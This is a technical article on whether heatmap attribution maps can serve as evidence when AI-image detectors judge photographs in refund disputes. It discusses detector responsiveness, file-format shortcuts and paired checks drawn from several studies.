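# Attribution maps as evidence when a detector does not respond to its input

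## What an attribution map claims, and what it needs from the detector

An attribution map is a picture of how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For a photograph, it is usually a heatmap laid over the original, with the parts that contributed most in red. A neural network computes its output from a very large number of parameters, and a person can't learn from reading them why a particular photograph got its score. An attribution map is an attempt to explain the output for one input at a time, after the model has produced it. Vendors also market these maps to people who have to act on a model's output. DuckDuckGoose, which sells detectors of faked images, recommends one kind of heatmap in *Explainable AI in Deepfake Detection* for the screens on which analysts review flagged material.

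Refund disputes show why someone would want an attribution map. China Daily (2025) describes an online toy seller in Guangxi whose customer wanted a refund for a 50-yuan plush toy without returning it, and sent a photograph in which the toy looked worn and dirty. The seller ran the photograph through a detection tool, which found signs of AI manipulation. The platform still sided with the buyer, and the seller won the appeal only after telling the story on social media. If the file had included a heatmap, a moderator at the platform might have seen the photograph with the verdict "AI-edited, 97%" and a red glow over the dirty patch of fur.

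Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, a study of forged photographs in marketplace reviews, that a detector outputs a single number, which a moderator cannot show to anyone and nobody can cite in an appeal. A human suspicion usually comes with a reason. The British potter Mollie Warrington, whose case appears in Infobae's *Pequeños comercios de Reino Unido denuncian reembolsos fraudulentos* (2026), doubted a customer's pictures of broken mugs because the shards did not add up to a whole mug, and anyone can check this by looking at the pictures. A heatmap seems to give a reason of this kind because it marks a place in the image, but whether it does depends on the detector it is meant to explain.

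### The score and the verdict

A detector, in this setting, is a classifier that scores a photograph for one property: whether an AI system generated or edited it. Its last layer produces a raw score called the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid, then squashes the logit z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 4 gives 0.98 and a logit of −8 gives 0.0003. Some developers first rescale the logit so that the probabilities match observed frequencies, which is called calibration. If the score passes a threshold, the detector fires, meaning that it classifies the photograph as fake. Developers choose the threshold using images with known labels, and they can move it later to change verdicts without changing any logits.

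The sigmoid matters for attribution maps because it hides changes in the logit when the probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose that blurring one patch of a photograph lowers the logit from 1 to −1. The probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If the blur instead lowers the logit from −6 to −8, also a change of 2, the probability falls only from 0.0025 to 0.0003, and most displays would show both values as zero. Such a probability is saturated, meaning that it barely changes even when the logit changes a lot. *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), notes that attribution methods can explain either the probability or the logit. Kuturin and colleagues make every method explain the raw logit, before sigmoid and calibration, which is the better choice for a detector whose probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1.

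### Four families of map

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as a procedure that takes a trained model and one input and returns an importance score for each feature of the input. The paper also notes that every method has to derive many unknown contributions from one output. A photograph of 336 by 336 pixels has 112,896 of them, so infinitely many maps are consistent with the same output. Each method adds its own assumptions to produce a single map, and the families of methods below differ most in what information they use from the detector.

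Gradient methods measure how fast the logit would change if one pixel's value changed by a minute amount while all the others stayed fixed. One backward pass through the network gives this slope for every pixel. The plain gradient map displays the size of each slope and ignores its sign. Such maps tend to be noisy, according to Nielsen and colleagues. They are also very local, since a minute change to one pixel is much smaller than a change such as removing a stain from a toy. Integrated gradients refines this method by starting from a neutral baseline image, such as a black or blurred one, and moving in small steps along a straight line to the actual photograph. It averages each pixel's slopes along the way and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the photograph and the baseline.

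Class activation maps are computed from values inside the network. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter in the last of these layers produces a small grid that records where in the image its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, the best-known method, weights each grid by the average slope of the score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and discards negative values. The result is coarse because the grids have far fewer cells than the photograph has pixels, and enlarging it to the photograph's size produces smooth blobs. Newer detectors often use a vision transformer instead, which cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. To use Grad-CAM there, the tokens must first be arranged into a grid, and Kuturin and colleagues warn that the choice of layer and of normalisation changes the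 map qualitatively.

Perturbation methods alter the photograph and record how the detector's score changes. Occlusion blurs or covers one patch at a time, runs the detector again, and takes the drop in the logit as that patch's contribution. RISE applies many random soft-edged masks to the image and averages the masks, each weighted by the score the detector gives to the masked image. Neither method needs access to the detector's internals, but both need hundreds of runs per photograph. Kuturin and colleagues measured about 45 seconds for an occlusion map and about 0.14 seconds for a Grad-CAM map. That difference is probably part of why DuckDuckGoose lists Grad-CAM as the choice for "fast review".

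Attention methods apply to transformers and show how the network mixes information between patches. In every layer, each token takes information from the others in proportions called attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies the tables of weights from successive layers, with an allowance for the part of each token that bypasses the mixing, to estimate how much of each patch reaches the final representation. The calculation does not use the detector's score. Many detectors, including those that Kuturin and colleagues built, consist of a ready-made image encoder and a small trained classifier, the head. For these detectors, rollout uses only the encoder, so the map does not depend on what the head has learned about forgery.

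### What a red patch can mean

Financial Express' *When customers are deceivers* describes a widely shared case in which a customer received a tray of eggs with one cracked, and used an AI tool to edit the photograph so that the whole tray appeared damaged. If a detector flagged this photograph and the heatmap were red over the broken eggs, a moderator would probably accept three claims at once, each of which needs separate evidence: that this region moved the score, that it is the region the customer edited, and that the verdict is right.

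The map bears directly only on the detector's score. If the method has worked, blurring the red eggs will lower the logit more than blurring some other part of the tray. Anyone with access to the detector can test this by blurring each region and comparing the scores. Occlusion comes close to measuring this effect by construction, whereas rollout does not measure it at all. Wang and colleagues describe a problem with even the direct test. Removing part of an image also damages the image, so it is hard to tell whether the score changed because important content was missing or because of the damage.

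Using the map to judge whether the customer edited those eggs requires assuming that the detector reacts at a given spot to traces of editing at that spot. This assumption is doubtful for AI-made images. Kuturin and colleagues describe the evidence of synthesis as a statistic spread over the frame and seldom a compact object. An editing tool may also leave traces outside the region it was meant to change and, in principle, none inside. A map could therefore show accurately what the detector responded to and still miss the eggs completely. It could also highlight the eggs for reasons unrelated to editing. Damage is usually the subject of a damage photograph and tends to be near the middle, so a blob drawn at the centre of the frame, without any detector, would often cover it too.

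How likely the verdict is to be right depends on how often the detector errs on photographs of this kind, which a heatmap doesn't show. When a detector wrongly flags a genuine photograph, something in the photograph still raised the score, and the software will colour it red just as it would on a forgery. Research on these maps can make this easy to forget. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) compares five explanation methods, using only fake images that the detector has already classified correctly. That is a sensible way to compare methods, but in a refund dispute nobody yet knows whether the detector classified the image correctly, since that is what the parties disagree about.

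DuckDuckGoose describes Grad-CAM as highlighting the regions that "drove the verdict". Strictly, this is a claim only about the score, but few people will read it that way when it appears beside the word "fake" on a moderator's screen.

### What the detector has to supply

An attribution map describes how a detector's output depends on its input, so even the modest claim that a region moved the score requires a score that changes with the input. Wang and colleagues list several conditions that researchers want a good attribution method to meet, one of which is that a feature the model does not depend on should get an attribution of zero. A detector that returns a logit of −8 for every photograph does not depend on any pixel, so the only correct map of it is blank.

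A real detector's output varies at least slightly. Suppose a detector's logit stays between −8.01 and −7.99 whichever patch of the egg photograph someone blurs. One patch still produces the largest drop, and a heatmap whose colours run from the map's lowest score to its highest will show that patch in the same full red it would use for a drop of five units. The viewer cannot tell from the map how large the effect was. This difficulty matters in practice. When Kuturin and colleagues ran the same kinds of map on two detectors, most maps of edited photographs beat random noise on the detector that caught more than a third of local edits, but none did on the detector that missed almost all of them.

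A red patch over the eggs is compatible with three different states of the detector. In the first, the detector does not respond to the edit. Its logit is nearly the same for the customer's original photograph and the altered one, and the red marks small fluctuations.

A detector may respond to something other than the edit. Passing a photograph through an editing tool can change its file format or compression as well as its content. If forged images in the training data mostly came in one format, the detector may have learned the format, and it will then give a high logit to authentic photographs saved the same way. Researchers call this kind of feature a shortcut, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but is not the property the detector is supposed to find. A map of this detector can be entirely accurate and still mislead, because it is what Kuturin and colleagues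 call a faithful map of the wrong cause.

The detector may instead respond to the edit, meaning that its logit rises when the broken eggs are added and nothing else about the file changes. An attribution map then has a relevant change to describe, though it may describe it badly. A detector can respond without firing. If the edit raises the logit from −6 to −2 and the threshold is 0, the detector misses the forgery, but a map can still trace the four-unit change. A missed forgery therefore does not by itself show that the detector is unresponsive. A detector may also fire because of the file format rather than the edit.

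Since the map looks much the same in all of these cases, the evidence that distinguishes them has to come from elsewhere, and most of it has to come first. Someone deciding whether to show a map to a reviewer first tests whether the detector's logit changes when the edit is added to an otherwise identical photograph, and whether it stays the same when only the format or compression changes. They then compute the map from the logit and test whether the method's maps change when the trained model is destroyed or replaced. Finally, they test the map itself, first by deleting what it highlights and measuring the fall in the score, then by comparing its position with the region that the editing tool changed. What the reviewer should see depends on how many of these steps the map has got through.

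## Checking that the detector responds at all

Testing whether a detector responds to an edit requires only matched versions of some photographs and a way to read the logit. It doesn't require an attribution method or access to the network's internals. Three runs of the detector per photograph are enough, whereas a single occlusion map needs hundreds.

### The paired check

The three runs cover the original photograph, the original saved again, and the edited photograph. The re-saved copy is necessary because an editing tool has to save its result, and a detector may react to the saving alone. The procedure is:

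1. Collect genuine photographs of the kind the detector will have to judge, and make one local edit in each with an AI tool.
2. Save the original again in the same format, size and quality as the edited version.
3. Run the detector on all three versions, record the logits z_original, z_resaved and z_edited, and note which versions make it fire.
4. Compute the harmless shift, h = z_resaved − z_original, and the response, r = z_edited − z_resaved.
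5. Compare r with h across the whole set of photographs.

The next table shows invented logits that four imaginary detectors, each with a threshold of 0, give for the photograph of the egg tray.

| Detector | Original | Re-saved | Edited | Harmless shift h | Response r | Fires on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8.00 | −8.02 | −7.99 | −0.02 | +0.03 | no |
| B | −6.0 | −5.8 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +3.8 | no |
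| C | −3.0 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +5.5 | +0.1 | yes |
| D | −4.0 | −3.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +5.2 | yes |

Detector A is unresponsive, because the broken eggs move its logit about as little as re-saving the file does. Detector B misses the forgery too, but the eggs raise its logit by nineteen times the shift from re-saving, so a map of B has a response to explain. Detector C flags the forgery, but it also flags the re-saved original, and the eggs add almost nothing to its score. It would still look better than B in any count of verdicts. Detector D is the only one that both responds to the eggs and flags the forgery.

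The comparison has to cover a set of photographs, because one photograph proves little. A simple summary is the median response with an interval around it, together with the share of photographs in which the response exceeds the largest harmless shift. The harmless shift is a better pass mark than a fixed number of logit units because it is measured on the detector's own scale, and that scale is arbitrary. Doubling the weights and the bias of a detector's last layer doubles every logit but changes no verdict at a threshold of 0. A consistently negative response also counts as a response, although it means that editing shifts the detector's output towards "genuine".

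In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) formalize the half of the check that uses harmless edits. They define the score shift of an image x under a transformation T as C(T(x)) − C(x), where C is the detector's probability that the image is AI-generated. They computed it for six published detectors, using two kinds of compression at many quality levels, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale, and found that none of the six was completely free of systematic shifts. Re-saving at several qualities is therefore safer than re-saving at one. They also point out that the subtraction cancels whatever the two versions have in common. The same reasoning justifies pairing edits with their originals, because if a dim kitchen gives a photograph an unusually low logit, it does so before and after the edit.

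Their score shift uses probabilities, so it can miss a large change in the logit when the probability is close to 0 or 1. The paired check avoids this by using logits throughout.

Besides re-saving, another harmless change worth trying is processing the image with a generative model in a way that leaves its meaning unchanged. *TGIF2* (2026), which introduces a dataset of locally edited photographs, notes that such processing can cause detectors to flag authentic images. A customer who brightens an authentic photograph with an AI tool may therefore raise the score without forging anything.

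### Making pairs that differ only in the edit

Step 1 is the hardest part of the check because many editing tools alter the whole frame. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) examines inpainting, in which a model repaints a marked region of a photograph. Tools based on latent diffusion, a common kind of image generator, compress the entire image into a compact code and then decode it. This leaves a faint trace everywhere, even outside the marked region. When Nebioglu and colleagues pasted the original pixels back outside that region, the performance of commercial detection services fell from over 90% to about 55%, close to guessing.

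In the paired check, the detector's response to the tool's raw output therefore mixes the effects of the broken eggs and the trace across the frame. Pasting the original pixels back everywhere else before the final save isolates the effect of the eggs. Both versions are worth scoring. A dishonest customer will probably send the file as the tool produced it, so the raw version shows how the detector will perform in use. The pasted version shows whether the detector reacts to the edited region at all, which it must do for a red patch over the eggs to be right.

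Preprocessing can also remove an edit before the network receives the image. In the detectors of Kuturin and colleagues, software scales the photograph's shorter side to 336 pixels, and the image encoder then receives only a central square. Of the 368 local edits in their test set, 98 lie partly outside that square. An edit entirely outside it cannot change what the encoder computes, so a response of zero to such an edit is due to the cropping and does not measure the detector's sensitivity to forgery.

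### The two detectors in the Kuturin study

Kuturin and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on 186,527 images. Of these, 169,751 are genuine photographs from public product reviews on one marketplace. The other 16,776 are wholly artificial. Ten image generators made them, with each picture based on a genuine review photograph and a written prompt. The researchers split the images by product, so no product in the test set of 37,312 images appears in the training set.

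The first-fix detector and the selected detector have the same architecture. Both use the pretrained Perception Encoder with its weights unchanged, and a head that also receives 44 hand-designed statistics of the pixel grid. They differ in how the researchers prepared the training files. For the first-fix detector, the researchers re-encoded only the artificial images, to match the genuine images' original WebP format. For the selected detector, they resized and encoded both classes as WebP in the same way. The first method taught the detector to recognise the re-encoding, which is a shortcut.

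Both detectors were trained on wholly generated fakes, and Kuturin and colleagues use local edits only as a diagnostic. Each of their 368 edits comes with the unedited background photograph and a reference mask that marks the region the tool was asked to change. In 183 cases the generator gpt-image-2 inserted an object into the scene, and in the other 185 the inpainting tool flux or bria repainted a region.

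The 368 edits come from 217 scenes, because many backgrounds are near-duplicates and one scene appears seven times. Repeated edits of one scene are weaker evidence than the same number of edits of different scenes, so the researchers computed most of their uncertainty intervals by resampling whole scenes. For their localisation scores, this made the intervals 5% to 64% wider than resampling single images did. A paired check on any set with repeated backgrounds also needs to resample whole scenes.

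The verdicts of the two detectors on these edits differ greatly:

| Edited photographs | First-fix detector fires on | Selected detector fires on |
|---|---|---|
| All 368 edits | 19 or 20 (5%) | 142 (39%) |
| Sample used to test maps | 4 of 100 (4%) | 75 of 200 (38%) |

The count is 19 or 20 because two runs differ on one photograph. The samples in the bottom row are subsets of the 368, drawn for two benchmarks of attribution maps. In the first benchmark, the detector under test classified 96 of the 100 edited photographs as real.

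### What a count of missed forgeries leaves open

This study counts an edited photograph as a miss when its raw logit is not above zero, so the number of misses does not show how far the edits moved the logit. The count would be the same if every missed edit had clearly raised the logit without bringing it above zero, as with the invented detector B. Kuturin and colleagues infer from the misses that the first-fix detector's output on the edited photographs is a nearly constant negative logit, but they do not report the paired changes in logit that would test this.

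The paper gives scores for both images in only one pair. The unedited photograph received a probability of 0.9999 and the inpainted version 0.03. Without calibration, these values would correspond to logits of about 9.2 and −3.5, a fall of almost 13. The researchers suspect that the unedited photograph is mislabelled as genuine, so the pair is weak evidence about edits in general. But it illustrates the problem with counting verdicts, because the edited version counts as an ordinary miss even though its score is far below that of the unedited photograph.

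Their description has some indirect support. No attribution map beat random noise on the first-fix detector, as one would expect if its logit hardly moved when parts of the image changed. However, when the researchers re-encoded a separate set of 3,000 genuine and wholly generated images in eight different ways, the detector's probability for the median image spanned more than 99% of the available range. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that this detector probably responds little to local edits but strongly to file encoding.

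Hits need the same scrutiny as misses. The study does not report how often the selected detector flags the unedited backgrounds, so some of its 142 hits could be photographs that it would have flagged anyway. There are probably few of these, because a closely related detector, trained on the same files without the 44 pixel statistics, wrongly flagged 0.76% of genuine test photographs. At that rate, there would be about three false alarms in 368. The estimate is rough, since the backgrounds came from several outside collections whose origin nobody confirmed. Even when editing does cause a hit, the detector may be responding to a trace across the whole frame, as in detection of ordinary inpainting output. Finding out would require the paired check with pasted-back pixels.

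Some misses occur only because of where the threshold is set. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) examines an older detector that frequently called fakes real when they came from generators absent from its training data. Moving the threshold on the logit recovered many of these fakes, which is possible only if their logits were already higher than those of most real images. On images from diffusion models, though, the logits of real and fake images overlapped heavily, so no threshold could separate them.

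Researchers often use a measure called AUROC to avoid depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine photograph, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC still compares different photographs with each other, which makes it less sensitive than a paired comparison. Suppose that the logits of the originals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that editing raises every logit by the same amount δ. Then

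AUROC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With invented values of σ = 3 and δ = 1, the AUROC is only 0.59, although the logit rose in every single pair. Variation between photographs hides most of the effect. A poor AUROC on edited images is therefore a reason to run the paired check, and cannot replace it. An AUROC very close to chance does limit how large a uniform response could be. Under the same assumptions, a value of 0.52 corresponds to a rise of about 0.2.

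### Why a high overall score hides the problem

The first-fix detector scored 0.9976 on its own re-encoded test set by the usual measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure summarizes how many fakes a detector finds and how many of its alarms are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The test set contained genuine photographs and wholly generated ones but no local edits, so the score could not show that the detector would miss about 95% of local edits.

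Adding a few local edits to the test would not have helped much. If 95% of the fakes in a test were wholly generated and 5% were local edits, a detector that caught 99% of the wholly generated fakes and only 5% of the local edits would still catch 94% of all fakes. Plain accuracy is even less informative when fakes are rare. Kuturin and colleagues note that a detector that labels everything real would be right 91% of the time on their data.

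A detector that averages well on earlier benchmarks can do much worse on the kind of image people actually dispute. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, mostly alongside claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. PE-518, one of the detectors tested on it, is built on the same family of encoder as the Kuturin detectors. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its success rates on fakes and on genuine photographs, averaged 95.00% over eight earlier benchmarks but was 60.55% on this one, where always answering "real" would score 50%. PE-518 correctly accepted 98.28% of the genuine photographs but caught only 22.83% of the fakes.

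A badly placed threshold cannot account for all of this loss. All ten purely visual detectors in the benchmark also had AUROCs 7 to 45 points below their averages on the earlier benchmarks. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so this drop means that their scores ranked fakes above genuine photographs less reliably.

Yu and colleagues also found the original photographs for 20 of the edited images, so they could run a version of the paired check using verdicts. They count a pair as correct only if the detector accepts the original and flags the edit. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the 24 systems they tested accepted both versions. One pair includes a photograph submitted as evidence that a fire hazard in front of a shop had been cleared. Two parked vehicles had been edited out of it, and none of the 24 systems told it apart from the original. Twenty pairs are too few for a precise rate,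 and a system can give both versions the same verdict but different logits. But the pairs show a weakness that is partly hidden in the average over 600 fakes, which also includes wholly generated scenes.

### Splitting the results by edit size

A local edit can cover anything from a small stain to most of the frame, and detectors do much better on large edits. The most detailed evidence comes from Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*. They trained three detectors, each with a different pretrained encoder, on wholly generated images but no local edits. They then tested the detectors on 337,272 edited images and 30,620 genuine ones from three existing datasets.

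All three detectors performed near chance on edits covering less than 5% of the image, and substantially better once the edited area exceeded 20%. The best detector, built on the DINOv3 encoder, did about as well on edits covering 65% of the image as on wholly generated pictures. The second-best needed more than 80%. Pandolfini and colleagues conclude that performance is particularly strong when edits cover more than 50% of the frame. They attribute the remaining difficulty with edits below 20% to the detectors' reliance on traces spread over the whole image, which a small edit leaves weak or absent.

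The DINOv3 detector had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.69 and 0.52 on the three datasets, which differ in editing tools as well as edit size. For four of the tools, the edited area averaged 56% of the image, and the detector's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.90. For Firefly and three versions of Flux, which are newer, the edited area averaged 5.5%, and the AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.45. Small edits and high-quality tools therefore occur together, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

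The values below 0.5 are odd because they mean the edited images tended to score lower than the genuine ones. Editing might have lowered the logit, or the photographs chosen for editing might already have had low logits. Comparing each photograph's scores before and after editing would distinguish these explanations.

The paper is also inconsistent about tools that regenerate the entire image to change one part. Its conclusion lists such images among both the successes and the failures. The results suggest that detection performance depends on the tool. The DINOv3 detector reached 0.96 on uncompressed images that Stable Diffusion 2 had fully regenerated, but only 0.60 on fully regenerated images across all tools.

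The edits in the Kuturin study are mostly in the difficult range. The median edit covers 8.4% of the frame, although the largest covers 71%. Kuturin and colleagues sorted them into size groups for scoring the maps:

| Share of the frame edited | Number of edits |
|---|---|
| up to 1% | 4 |
| over 1%, up to 5% | 101 |
| over 5%, up to 15% | 165 |
| over 15%, up to 35% | 82 |
| over 35% | 16 |

The paper does not break down either detector's hits by these groups, so the selected detector's overall rate of 39% might combine a high rate on large edits with a rate near zero on small ones. The effect of edit size is also hard to separate from that of the editing tool, because 78 of the 101 edits between 1% and 5% came from gpt-image-2.

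A paired check can separate the effects of stain size and editing tool by varying each independently. One tool can add stains covering 2%, 10% and 40% of the same plush toy, and a second tool can repeat the series. The median response for each combination shows where, as the stain shrinks, the logit stops moving more than it does under a harmless change. If it stops at 10%, a heatmap over a 2% stain is not supported by a measured response, even if the detector does well on the whole set.

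## When the detector responds to something other than the edit

Detector C in the table of invented logits flagged the photograph of the broken eggs, but it also flagged the original once someone had saved it again. An attribution method could accurately show how much each patch raised this detector's logit, and a moderator would still learn nothing about the eggs, because the detector responds to re-saving rather than to the edit. A better attribution method cannot correct this, which is why Kuturin and colleagues argue that developers have to control shortcuts before they evaluate explanations.

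### File format as a stand-in for the label

Format shortcuts are common because researchers usually collect genuine and artificial images in different ways. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compares six datasets used to train and test detectors. All six store the artificial images as PNG, a lossless format, while nearly all the genuine images had been compressed as JPEGs, which discards fine detail.

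To find out whether detectors learn this difference, Grommelt and colleagues trained several on one of the datasets, GenImage, and then compressed the generated test images. The detectors increasingly classified them as genuine. Compression might have caused this by destroying the traces of generation, so the researchers also compressed genuine photographs stored as PNG files, which had no such traces. One detector correctly classified 80% of these photographs as genuine before compression, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. It had learned to treat compression as a sign of authenticity.

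They also found that detectors could use image size as a shortcut, because each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size while the real photographs vary in size. Removing both shortcuts from the training data raised the accuracy of two types of network by more than 11 percentage points on images from generators they had not been trained on.

A detector can also do badly on compressed images without having learned a shortcut. Ricker and colleagues distinguish the two cases by which way the scores move. If compression only destroys evidence, fakes score lower and genuine images score higher, so the average shifts roughly cancel. If the detector has learned compression as a cue, the shifts do not cancel, and often both classes move the same way. They demonstrated this with three small detectors that differed only in how the training files were prepared. The table gives the average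 change in the probability of "fake" when test images were compressed as JPEGs at a range of qualities.

| Training files | Change for genuine images | Change for fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Only genuine images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Only fakes compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 |

Accuracy can hide the problem. On one dataset, compression pushed the scores of AIDE, a published detector, towards "genuine" for both classes, yet its average accuracy rose.

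### How the Kuturin detectors learned the format

The genuine photographs in the Kuturin study were WebP files because their hosting service had re-encoded them, while the generated images were JPEGs. When trained on these files as collected, the strongest detector reached a PR-AUC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.9999. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of fakes in the test set, here 0.092.

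Splitting the images by product did not help, because the two classes differed in format in both the training and test sets. Kuturin and colleagues treated the near-perfect score as a warning and re-encoded the generated test images as WebP. The PR-AUC fell to 0.7254. At the threshold where 95% of its alarms were correct, the detector found 34% of the fakes, down from 100%.

As in the work on JPEG, re-encoding might have erased real evidence. The researchers ran the same test on five public detectors, whose scores changed by at most 0.07, and concluded that the re-encoding was not destructive. This control is rather weak because the public detectors' scores started at only about 0.10 to 0.30 and had little room to fall. A second detector, which the researchers trained on the same files with a different image encoder, DINOv3, provides better evidence. Its score fell by only 0.032, so enough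 information to separate the classes must have survived.

The researchers first tried to fix this by re-encoding the generated training images as WebP too. The resulting first-fix detector scored 0.9976 on test images prepared in the same way. But when the researchers checked a few dozen files by hand, they found that it labelled every file that had gone through their own encoder as fake, including genuine photographs. It caught the fakes they had re-encoded, but only 5 of 20 fakes in their native JPEG format. It accepted all 15 genuine photographs in the form their host had saved them.

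The detector flagged 24.7% of the full set of native fakes, and the median probability of "fake" was 0.0004. Re-encoding only the fakes had changed the shortcut from the file format to the encoder, because the fakes then carried the trace of the researchers' encoder while the genuine photographs still carried that of the hosting service's.

The second repair was to resize the images of both classes to 1,200 pixels on the long side and save them as WebP with identical settings. At the same time the researchers removed the 44 hand-designed pixel statistics, which they considered the detector's main sensors of compression. The median probability for native fakes rose to 0.9999. To find out which change was responsible, they trained all four combinations three times each and measured the average PR-AUC on native files:

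| | Only fakes re-encoded | Both classes re-encoded |
|---|---|---|
| With the 44 statistics | 0.680 | 0.892 |
| Without them | 0.716 | 0.857 |

Giving both classes the same final encoding raised the score by 0.176 on average, with a standard error of 0.009. Removing the statistics gained nothing on average, since it helped slightly while the shortcut was available and hurt slightly once it was gone, so the selected detector keeps them. The low score of 0.716 also shows that removing the statistics could not have been enough, because the image encoder could detect the difference in encoding without them.

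A developer who looked only at each recipe's own re-encoded test images would have chosen the wrong recipe, because on those images the one-sided repair scored 0.998 and the two-sided repair 0.984 with the statistics included.

Matching the final encoding still leaves differences in content between real and generated images. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) also reduces these differences by pairing genuine images with generated variants of them, so that both classes show similar scenes. In the audit by Ricker and colleagues, the resulting detector, B-Free, gave stable scores under light and moderate JPEG compression, although it was more sensitive on their second dataset, especially for fakes.

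### What changes when the same image is saved differently

The two-sided repair equalises only the last step in a file's history. A generated image that was once a JPEG and a photograph that has passed through a phone and a hosting service can still differ after both are encoded as WebP. Kuturin and colleagues trained a classifier on the 44 statistics alone, and it reached a PR-AUC of 0.7145 on the re-encoded files, against 0.254 for guessing. In the same experiment, adding the statistics to the image encoder's output improved the score by only 0.0009, so the selected detector hardly needs them.

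A more direct test is to save the same image in different ways and see whether the verdict changes. The researchers scored 1,500 genuine and 1,500 wholly generated images, each under eight encoding histories, including the native file, a lossless copy and several kinds of compression. The lossless copies gave the same PR-AUC as the native files, as they should.

| | First-fix detector | Selected detector |
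|---|---|---|
| Range of the probability for the median image | 0.9988 | 0.0001 |
| Images whose verdict changes under some history | 59.0% | 33.0% |
| Generated images whose verdict changes | 97.5% | 59.1% |
| Genuine images whose verdict changes | 20.5% | 6.9% |

The last row follows from the two above it, because half the images are genuine. Re-encoding moved the selected detector's probability by 0.99 or more for a quarter of the images, although the median change was small. Saturation may also explain some of the apparent stability.

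The same test would be useful in an individual dispute and would take a few extra runs of the detector. If the verdict on the egg photograph depends on how someone saves it, a map of one version cannot support the accusation. A change in verdict would not clear the customer either, because verdicts changed far more often for generated images than for genuine ones.

The test has two gaps that matter for refund disputes. It contains no local edits, and its genuine photographs all come from one marketplace, whose hosting service had already re-encoded them. A detector that checks customers' uploads may receive files straight from a phone, and the study does not measure how often the selected detector would wrongly flag them.

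### The trace that editing leaves across the whole frame

With a locally edited photograph, identical file formats are not enough to make the detector respond to the edited region. The faint trace that latent-diffusion tools leave across the frame can raise the score as well. It comes from the autoencoder, the part of such a tool that compresses the image into a short code and reconstructs it. Nebioglu and colleagues explain the effect with the law of total variance. If x is the original image and z is its code, then

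Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

A reconstruction that minimises squared error is close to E[x | z], the average of all images x that share the code z. It therefore loses the variation that the code does not capture, much of which is fine random noise from the camera sensor. This argument assumes that the code contains almost none of that noise, which is plausible but not guaranteed. The paper's measurements support the argument, because passing a photograph through the autoencoder without editing it reproduced 97.3% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum.

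Inpainting Exchange pastes the original pixels back outside the edited region to test whether detectors rely on this background trace. A detector that responds to the generated content should still flag the resulting image. The test uses 30,000 matched sets, each containing a genuine photograph, the ordinary edited version and the exchanged version. All the images were saved through the same JPEG procedure so that detectors could not use format differences as a shortcut.

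The two commercial services' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 55% almost entirely because they missed edits. They rarely flagged genuine photographs. In tests on 1,000 images each, they detected 83% and 86% of ordinary edits but only 10% and 12% of exchanged ones.

Exchanging pixels could have caused this drop in some other way, such as by creating a seam or an unnatural mix of two kinds of image. Nebioglu and colleagues therefore varied the generated content, the background and the seam separately. The table shows how often Corvi2023, a detector that relies on frequency patterns, flagged each version.

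| Version of the photograph | Generated content | Background through the autoencoder | Seam | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | no | no | no | 1% |
| Genuine, passed through the autoencoder | no | yes | no | 91% |
| Edited, with the original content pasted back into the edited region | no | yes | yes | 88% |
| Ordinary edit | yes | yes | no | 89% |
| Exchanged | yes | no | yes | 11% |
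| Edited by a model without an autoencoder | yes | no | no | 10% |

Removing all the generated content lowers the rate by one percentage point, but restoring the background lowers it by 78. The seam makes no apparent difference to the rate, since versions with a seam appear at both ends of the range. The paper labels all six versions "real" for this comparison, which is odd for the three that contain generated content, but the differences in the rate do not depend on the label.

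The row with a 91% rate and no edit matters most to a customer, because any harmless tool that passes a photograph through such an autoencoder could have the same effect.

The generated content contains some evidence. When Corvi2023 received only the edited region, it reached about 75% accuracy for both ordinary and exchanged edits. In the complete image, however, the background had at least 36 times the effect of the generated content for Corvi2023 and the two commercial services. For B-Free and SPAI, another published detector, the background had only about twice the effect.

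### The result by size of edit

B-Free did best on exchanged images, with an overall accuracy of 81.1%. Most of that strength comes from large edits, as the share of edited images it caught in each size group shows:

| Share of the frame edited | Ordinary edits caught | Exchanged edits caught |
|---|---|---|
| up to 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| over 40% | 100% | 99% |

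For the smallest edits, restoring the background lowers the detector's performance by 44 percentage points. The generated region is identical in both versions, so the difficulty of small edits cannot explain the drop. The near-perfect results on ordinary small edits must depend mostly on the rest of the frame.

B-Free catches 51% of the fakes and wrongly flags only about 2% of genuine photographs, so it does respond to some small edits. Nebioglu and colleagues are too pessimistic when they describe the 51% as chance. An attribution map of B-Free could therefore show real evidence inside a small edited region, even though the background dominates the score.

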